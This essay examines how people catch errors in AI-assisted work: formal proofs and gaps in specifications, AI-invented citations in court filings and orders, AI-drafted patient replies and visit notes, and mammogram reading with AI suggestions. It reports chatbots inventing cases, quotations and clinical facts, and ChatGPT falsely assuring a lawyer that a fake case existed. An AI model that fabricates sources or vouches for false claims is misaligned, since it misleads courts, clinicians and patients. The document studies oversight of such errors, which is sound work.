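A machine-checked proof can show that code meets its specification for every permitted input. Someone first writes the specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A separate program then checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

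Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test tries many inputs to see whether any crashes the program, and Claude turned it into the mathematical statement that no input within certain limits can crash the program. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, too long for anyone to read, but the proof checker Rocq checked them all.

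A program that violates its specification can't be proved correct, so trying to write the proof can expose the bug. Claude found bugs this way that testers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that ordinary testing is unlikely to try. Claude fixed bugs it found and proved the new versions correct.

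The proofs found errors in these libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. If developers prove new code correct before releasing it, they can find the same kinds of errors before anyone uses the program. In *Cyber Defence* (New York Times, November 2026), Metz reports that several companies are building AI systems that could verify a program in hours or days.

### When the specification is wrong

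Each of Anthropic's proofs covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it, so a library proven never to crash can still return the wrong answer. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of chip.

The order function shows how a serious error can remain despite a correct proof. Suppose the specification only requires the function to return exactly the named customer's orders when the name consists of letters. The vulnerable version meets that requirement because SQL injection needs an apostrophe, so a checker would accept the proof. If the specification instead covers every possible string, the proof fails and the developer discovers the vulnerability before release.

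Even the wider specification doesn't cover who is asking. With the injection vulnerability fixed, a stranger can still type "Smith" and read Smith's orders, and the proof remains valid. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, likewise says in its guide to verification that code can be mathematically correct and still do harm if the specification leaves out an important requirement.

Errors can also lie in parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover. The programming blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, reports that a tester then used Claude to help run the program 105 million times. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs outside what the proofs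 covered, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

An experiment from December 2026 indicates how much of the difficulty lies in working out the right rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns errors in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, usually without crashing. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs that contained 21 known bugs of this kind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results:

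| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of the code | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

Once Claude had the rule, it found nearly every bug by reviewing the code or trying to prove it correct. The rule hardly helped fuzzing, which looks for crashes, because these bugs rarely cause them.

AI systems are getting better at inferring the rule. In the version of the test without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by reviewing the code, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the newest models could recall most of the bugs made public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the models found zero, one and five respectively, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement.

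A model that infers the rules from the code can detect contradictions in it. The model has much less evidence of the error when the developer misunderstood the task from the start and wrote code that is consistently wrong. Thoughtworks therefore advises teams to review the specification even when an AI agent does the rest. For the order function, the reviewer would have to ask who is allowed to see Smith's orders, and the answer may not be in the code.

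## Invented court cases in legal filings

Anyone can check whether a court case exists, whereas it can be hard to tell whether a program does what its users need. American lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and each citation shows where the decision is published. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Free websites show which case a citation refers to. Chatbots sometimes invent cases, with names and citations. A search would expose them within a minute or two, but many people file them in court without searching.

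### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed a two-year deadline for suing. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he had never used before, for cases supporting the argument. Judge Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) reconstructs what happened next.

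| Date in 2023 | Days since filing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Mata's lawyers file a paper that cites the invented cases |
| 15 March | 14 | Avianca's lawyers reply that they cannot find most of the cases, and list seven |
| 11–12 April | 41–42 | Castel, who has also searched without success, orders copies of nine decisions |
| 25 April | 55 | Mata's lawyers submit excerpts, most of them written by ChatGPT |
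| 4 May | 64 | Castel orders an explanation of why he should not impose a penalty |
| 25 May | 85 | Schwartz admits that the cases came from ChatGPT and are fake |
| 22 June | 113 | Castel fines two lawyers and their firm $5,000 |

The detection delay was 14 days from the filing, plus however long the cases had been in Schwartz's draft. It took another 99 days to get the lawyers to admit the error and to decide the penalty. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that the lawyers also had to write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

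Looking up all nine decisions on free websites would have taken perhaps 20 minutes, and Schwartz testified that he knew about these sites. He had searched for one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz did this before the first filing or only before the second, but either way he submitted the case afterwards. He assumed that ChatGPT had found it somewhere he couldn't, perhaps among unpublished decisions. His search had produced evidence of the error, but he explained it away, much as people with automation bias disregard instrument readings that contradict the computer.

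Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after reading it for style and grammar. He had not looked at any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Whether Avianca's lawyers noticed in time depends on what counts as harm. Castel did not accept the invented cases as law, so the error did not decide Mata's claim. But Avianca spent time and money searching for the cases, which Castel lists among the harms. By that standard, an opponent can hardly ever catch an invented case in time. The judge's ruling is a more useful threshold for harm, because from then on a party can lose a lawsuit based on invented cases.

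### The cases on record

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 1,522 decisions at the end of May 2026. By 12 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gives a slightly later count of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

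Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Pfefferkorn's Stanford analysis, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examines the lawyers in 114 American cases from the database, with court orders dated between June 2023 and October 2025.

The 114 cases involved 129 law firms and government offices. Solo practitioners made up 50% of these, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers made up 40%. Only seven firms had more than 100 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty paper in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies that fit neither label. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools, so paying for a legal product did not rule out the problem.

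Small firms may make this mistake more often because they have fewer people to check a draft and, like Schwartz's firm, may lack a full research subscription. Pfefferkorn's figures can't confirm this because they don't include how many papers firms of each size file. The database also omits invented cases caught before filing, so large firms may produce as many as small ones but have junior lawyers who catch more of them.

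Newer models still produce false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or paired one case's name with another's reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. An experienced lawyer may know at once that a supposed landmark case is fake, but can't rely on the same knowledge to spot a fake obscure one.

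### Why the database gives no catch rate

An invented case enters the database only after someone notices it, a court writes about it and the decision reaches Charlotin. Many never get that far. *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake Cites* (2026) appeared in March on *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a blog written mostly by law professors, after six American courts had reported fake citations or quotations on a single Friday. According to the post, judges miss many fakes and pass over others without comment. Most state trial courts give only the outcome, and many of their written decisions never reach Westlaw.

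The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knew of incidents anecdotally but did not systematically track them nationwide.

Measuring how often invented cases are caught before a ruling would require an audit of randomly chosen filings that also recorded which invented cases an opponent or judge had noticed by then. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, whose AI checker found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models existed. Those errors were human and the briefs were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate.

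Checking the citations would be the easy part of an audit, because the non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a free tool that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million on file. Collecting the filings would be harder. Federal courts keep theirs in one system, but most American lawsuits are in state courts, which have no single system.

Without an audit, even the trend is hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. People may be filing fewer invented cases, or judges may have stopped writing about a problem they now see every week. The count is still rising in Canada, where a separate database recorded 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026 (Droit-inc, *Jurisprudence inventée par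 l'IA*, 2026).

### Opponents who check and opponents who don't

People tend to discover invented cases after the filing but before the judgment, as in Mata. The lawyer who submits a filing wants its cases to be real because they help the client, but the opposing lawyer would gain from finding that they aren't. The opposing lawyer is paid to look for weaknesses in the other side's argument and usually has days or weeks to do so before the judge rules. Judges and their clerks also look up important cases before deciding. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no opponent with a reason to check the answer.

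Lawyers often don't check the cases cited by the other side, however. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) explains why a sensible lawyer might skip this. Many citations support side issues that nobody disputes. Westlaw can check a whole document at once, but someone still has to review the warnings, rule out typing errors and write up the result, all at the client's expense.

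In Nuvola v. Wright, a Minnesota case, a lawyer admitted that he hadn't reviewed the cases his opponent cited. The judge alone discovered the fakes, after the hearing, and wrote that courts should not be "the last line of defense". In Landberg v. City of New York, in May 2026, appeal judges questioned two lawyers who had missed the false citations in their opponent's brief. The city's lawyer had read the brief but focused on a different issue.

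In the federal appeal Perez-Castillo v. Blanche, it was again the judges who found the errors. Roughly half of the cases cited in one brief did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. The court fined the lawyer $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

Some courts now give opponents a financial reason to check filings for invented citations. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented quotations and citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees. One reason was that the other side's lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised the matter, as McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* explains.

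In all four lawsuits the judges noticed what the opponent had missed, but when both miss a fake, no court writes about it.

### Errors that reached court orders

Judges' offices also use AI, and the lawyers in a case can't check a judge's draft for errors until the court publishes it. Two federal judges issued faulty orders in 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the errors.

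On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the lawsuit, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who appeared nowhere in the case. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors in a motion. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version with the original date, removed the first version from the public record and called the mistakes clerical.

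In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities lawsuit on 23 July. The defendants' lawyers had found that it attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and reported the opposite of some cases' actual outcomes.

The cause was confirmed later than the errors, in letters from the judges dated 20 and 21 October. A clerk of Wingate's had used the AI tool Perplexity and an intern of Neals's had used ChatGPT, the judges explained in the letters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither order had gone through the usual review in the judges' offices. The reports mention false quotations, people and outcomes but no wholly invented case, so checking only that the cited cases existed would probably not have exposed the errors.

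In H. C. v. Contreras, a California appeals court reversed the trial court's judgment on 28 May 2026 and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry for the decision lists one invented case and one misstated rule of law. It attributes the use of AI to both a lawyer and a judge, though the court only implied that AI was used. The correction came on appeal, after the trial court had given judgment, so the error counts as missed under the definition of the catch rate.

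An appeal does not always overturn an order that cites invented cases. Torres Campos v. Munoz concerned a divorced couple's dispute over their dog. The ex-wife's lawyer cited cases that did not exist, and the ex-husband's lawyer failed to notice and copied them into a draft order for the trial court to sign. The ex-husband appealed. Although the cases were known to be fake by then, the appeals court ruled in March 2026 that he had given up the right to object because his own lawyer had submitted the draft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that the order stands.

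### How invented cases spread

In Torres Campos, invented cases passed from one side's brief into the other side's draft and from there into a court order. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that this could become common. Law firms keep old briefs so that lawyers can reuse passages, and judges cite earlier opinions. Each reuse makes an invented case look more genuine because later readers find it in a document that a professional has signed.

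Even people who know that a case is fake can pass it on. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm included three of the invented cases in the list of authorities in their first brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake. Castel attached the text of Varghese to his opinion as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis copied it into their databases as ordinary text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within a few days both had replaced it with an image that users couldn't search or click on, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

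Both companies now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations, and they leave those citations unlinked. This seems to work for known fakes, but it does nothing about fakes that nobody has noticed. By June 2026, other courts had cited the Mata decision more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese, and it did so to illustrate the danger. These counts are weak evidence against Haber's argument, because Varghese is probably the best-known fake case in the world.

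### Real cases, wrongly described

Looking up a citation shows only that the case exists. If a chatbot cites a real case for something the court never decided, somebody has to read the opinion to find the error. Hicks adds two errors that are even harder to find. A real decision may no longer be valid because a higher court has overturned it, which lawyers check with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case. A brief may also concede a point the client could have won, and only a lawyer who knows the client's case will notice.

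Misdescribed cases are already common among the errors that courts notice. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, someone had cited a real source for a claim it did not support. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that said in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. These errors take more effort to find than invented cases, so a larger share of them probably goes unnoticed.

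AI can help check citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI checkers on 1,300 passages with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contained planted errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 82.8% of the errors. It caught 84.0% of the misdescribed cases but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Its overall score implies that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. Far fewer than a quarter of the citations in ordinary briefs are likely to be wrong, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings there, and a busy lawyer might stop reading them.

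Demir tested whether models answer "none of these" when no available description fits a case. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and several short statements of what a cited case had decided. The correct statement was missing from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Six general-purpose models chose a wrong statement in 38 to 86% of those 1,670. These were mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest models may do better. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, chose a wrong statement in 30% of the questions with no correct statement. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions where a correct statement was present, so a lawyer using it would have to reread many sound cases.

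Correcting the errors someone has noticed can make the remaining ones harder to find. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk noticed invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports.

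*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a Delaware case, Leiske v. Kidd, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in place. The opponent could then no longer search the opinion for the exact words and find them missing within seconds, and instead had to read the opinion and work out what the court had decided.

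## Messages and notes that AI drafts and doctors sign

When a doctor approves a reply or visit note that an AI system drafted, usually nobody else has the job of checking it, whereas an opponent and a judge may still notice an invented case after a lawyer files it. Doctors are well placed to check drafts because they have years of training and often know the patient. But they are short of time, which is why hospitals bought the drafting software.

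### Where a doctor can still stop an error

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can write to their doctors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model drafts a reply to the patient's message, which the doctor can edit, send as it is, or ignore and write a new one. Once the doctor has sent the reply, the patient is most likely to notice an error, but patients usually write because they don't know the answer.

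Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five steps. A microphone records the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the doctor reviews and approves the draft, and the final version enters the patient's record.

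Errors can arise in both the transcript and the draft. In one test of dental dictation, an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day became at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also often drops or confuses "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. The language model then selects what to include, so the draft can leave out something important even if the transcript is perfect.

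The doctor can compare the draft with their memory of the visit, and with the recording or transcript if the product keeps either. Some products delete both, and O'Kane and colleagues recommend automatic deletion where appropriate. Once these are deleted, only the people who were in the room can say what the patient told the doctor.

A wrong reply to a patient can cause harm the same evening, but a drug allergy missing from a note may cause no harm for years, until somebody prescribes the drug. That leaves far more time to catch the omission, but people are unlikely to look unless something prompts them.

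### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

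On average, the 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four.

The figures also imply that, for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text but left the error in, because at least 65% missed the error and no more than 45% sent the draft unchanged. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have judged these doctors careful.

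In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors could miss an even larger share of errors in practice, where faulty drafts are probably rarer, though they might also be more careful with real patients. The sample was small, and the published summaries include no results for doctors who answered without drafts, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes doctors would have made on their own.

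Doctors in real clinics ignore most drafts. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts, and in one pilot they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that doctors in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

In a rough calculation, doctors stop far more dangerous drafts by not using them than by noticing the errors. In a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, that doctors use 20% of drafts regardless of quality, and that they miss two thirds of the dangerous ones they use. They would use 14 dangerous drafts and send about nine with the error uncorrected. They would stop 56 errors by ignoring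 the draft and only about five by noticing the mistake. These rates come from different studies, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that more errors could reach patients simply because doctors start using more of the drafts.

### Inventions and omissions in visit notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of errors in AI-written notes. The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them acted. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted inventions, which were sentences in the note that the transcript did not support, and omissions, which were relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's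 diagnosis or treatment.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row, which follows from the others, is the most useful for a doctor about to sign. An invention was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three quarters of the major errors. About 30% of the inventions were negations, which reversed a fact from the consultation. Major inventions appeared most often in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

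These rates are averages over 18 experiments, some of which made the notes worse. When the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes, compared with four under an earlier set of instructions. One of the two best versions produced one major invention and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major inventions and no major omissions. The model dates from June 2023, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe.

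Commercial products make similar kinds of errors. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors and 60% of the most severe ones. One note recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker, and others invented diagnoses. The typical summary had no errors for a headache consultation in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis, but five for a rash consultation in which the doctor was unsure.

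*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation in which a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, still left information out of 25 of 100 clinical summaries and made up information in two. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-4, and stronger models have appeared since.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, doctors invented slightly more than GPT-4 but omitted less. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a study of 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians in which human notes scored higher on every measure, including accuracy and thoroughness. Even if the error rates were equal, detection would differ, because a doctor who signs a draft didn't decide what to leave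 out and may not know what is missing.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

A doctor can compare a false statement on the screen with what they remember, but to notice an omission they have to remember the missing fact without a prompt. O'Kane and colleagues also note that a reviewer must recognise what is absent.

Checking for omissions also takes more work than checking for inventions. In Asgari's study, the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript had 110. A reviewer can check for inventions by finding support for each of the note's 29 sentences, but checking for omissions means going through all 110 sentences of the transcript and deciding which ones belong in the note. Most of them don't, since a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation.

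A note with an omission can also look complete. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which software shortened a list of four allergies to one. In another note, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed, and the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed". A professional transcriptionist corrected the text and the doctor signed it, but neither restored the abbreviation, so the signed note gave a normal-looking dose on a fixed schedule.

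Doctors fill some of the gaps in AI-written notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. Some of the added text may have been test results or examination findings that nobody had said aloud, so these figures don't measure how many omissions the doctors caught.

### What review achieved with dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues argue for human review, writing that it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016, years before generative AI scribes. The software only converted the doctor's words into text, and a professional transcriptionist corrected the text before the doctor saw it.

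| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed about 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. The doctors' figure is more relevant to a clinic with an AI scribe, which usually has no transcriptionist. Removing half is still good evidence that review works, because the transcriptionists had already removed most of the errors from the text the doctors checked.

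Even the doctors' result may not apply to AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, warns against applying evidence from older speech recognition to all current products, because a scribe also interprets the conversation. Many dictation errors are obvious nonsense. In one of Zhou's examples, a patient who had been driving a Camry was "driving an Academy". A language model's errors tend to be fluent and medically plausible, so a doctor skimming the note may miss them.

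Delay can make review harder too. Half of the doctors' reviews in Zhou's study came more than 23 hours after the corrected text was ready, and one came after 146 days. AI may shorten the delay. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports that doctors in a network of emergency departments finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients admitted or kept for observation and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged patients. They presumably remembered more of the visit, but the study did not test whether they caught more errors.

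### How much doctors edit

Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 pilot study, the median note had 9.0% of its AI-written words changed, and doctors left 14.9% of notes untouched. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. These figures cover only 960 of the 7,545 AI-written notes, because the vendor didn't report the measure for the others. A study of 207 clinicians, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), found four who accepted their drafts with almost no changes.

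Many edits concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27.3% involved medication. One doctor replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 milligrams. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to" where the draft had sounded too certain. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't tell which edits corrected an error or how many errors the doctors had missed.

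Doctors can make many edits to an AI's notes without improving them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes on simulated cases from g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients. They often edited the notes, and across the study's groups they saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. But independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. Many of the edits only shortened the notes.

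If doctors came to trust their scribes more over time, they might check less. The studies from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence on this. Guo and colleagues collected notes over more than ten months but did not measure whether editing changed. The closest evidence is a controlled trial from July 2026, *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*. Revisions per document fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after doctors got an AI writing assistant, and from 1.27 to 1.23 in a group without it. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

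Even a clear fall in editing would be hard to interpret, because doctors might edit less either because the drafts have improved or because they have stopped reading carefully. Planting errors in the same doctors' drafts in their first month with the tool and again a year later would help separate the two explanations.

### After the signature

Errors in signed notes can spread because later readers assume a professional has checked the text, much as invented cases spread when lawyers reuse old briefs. Guo and colleagues warn that wrong details in an otherwise plausible note are hard for those readers to detect, and that doctors can copy them into later notes. An error can also spread on the day of the visit, because some AI scribes use a single recording to produce a note, a referral letter and a summary for the patient.

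A doctor who sees the patient a month later would read in the oxycodone note that they take the drug every four hours. If the patient says they take it only on bad days, the doctor may correct the record, or may conclude that the patient isn't following instructions. A pharmacist could find the error by comparing the note with the original prescription, but would need a reason to open both. Zhou and colleagues did not follow the patient, so what happened is unknown.

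Errors in medical records can harm patients. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of malpractice cases in which incorrect information was the most common contributing factor related to electronic records, and contributed to 20% of the cases reviewed. The analysis covers record errors in general, most of them presumably made by people, and includes only harm that led to a claim.

AI systems increasingly read the records as well. Some scribes use a patient's existing record when they draft a new note, and other tools summarise the whole record for a doctor who has not met the patient. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten doctors assessed such summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate",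 which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A doctor can find that mistake by comparing the summary with the record, but can't find a mistake that was already in a signed note this way, because the summary and the record will agree.

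## Mammograms read with AI

A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has nothing to check it against in the way that a doctor signing a visit note can compare it with their memory of the visit. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram every year or two, and radiologists decide from the images whom to recall for further tests. Only what happens to the woman afterwards shows whether they decided correctly.

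### False alarms and missed cancers

False alarms come to light quickly, because more images or a tissue sample usually rule out cancer within weeks of a healthy woman's recall. But when a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, nobody orders more tests, and the mistake may stay hidden until she feels a lump. Doctors call a cancer an interval cancer if they diagnose it after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so harm has often begun by the time anyone notices.

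An interval cancer can occur without anyone having made a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme that invites women every two years. Three radiologists reread the original mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing which women had developed cancer. They would have recommended further tests for 37 of the 119 women, whose cancers the researchers call potentially missed. They saw too little reason to recommend tests for the other 82, perhaps because the tumour grew later or dense tissue hid it.

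| Time from screening to diagnosis | All interval cancers | Potentially missed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 14 | 4 |
| 7 to 12 months | 30 | 11 |
| 13 to 18 months | 36 | 8 |
| 19 to 24 months | 39 | 14 |

Of the 37 potentially missed cancers, 22 were diagnosed more than a year after the screening. The table also leaves out cancers that radiologists overlooked at one screening and found at the next, because those count as detected at the later screening.

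In 15 of the 37 cases, doctors had suspected a problem at the time and investigated further, sometimes with a biopsy, but dropped the suspicion when the tests did not find the cancer.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear measurement of how wrong AI advice affects the reading of mammograms. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a category on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The category helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

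| Readers | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job and still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that were too high. In a clinic, that mistake would lead to unnecessary tests, which would soon reveal it.

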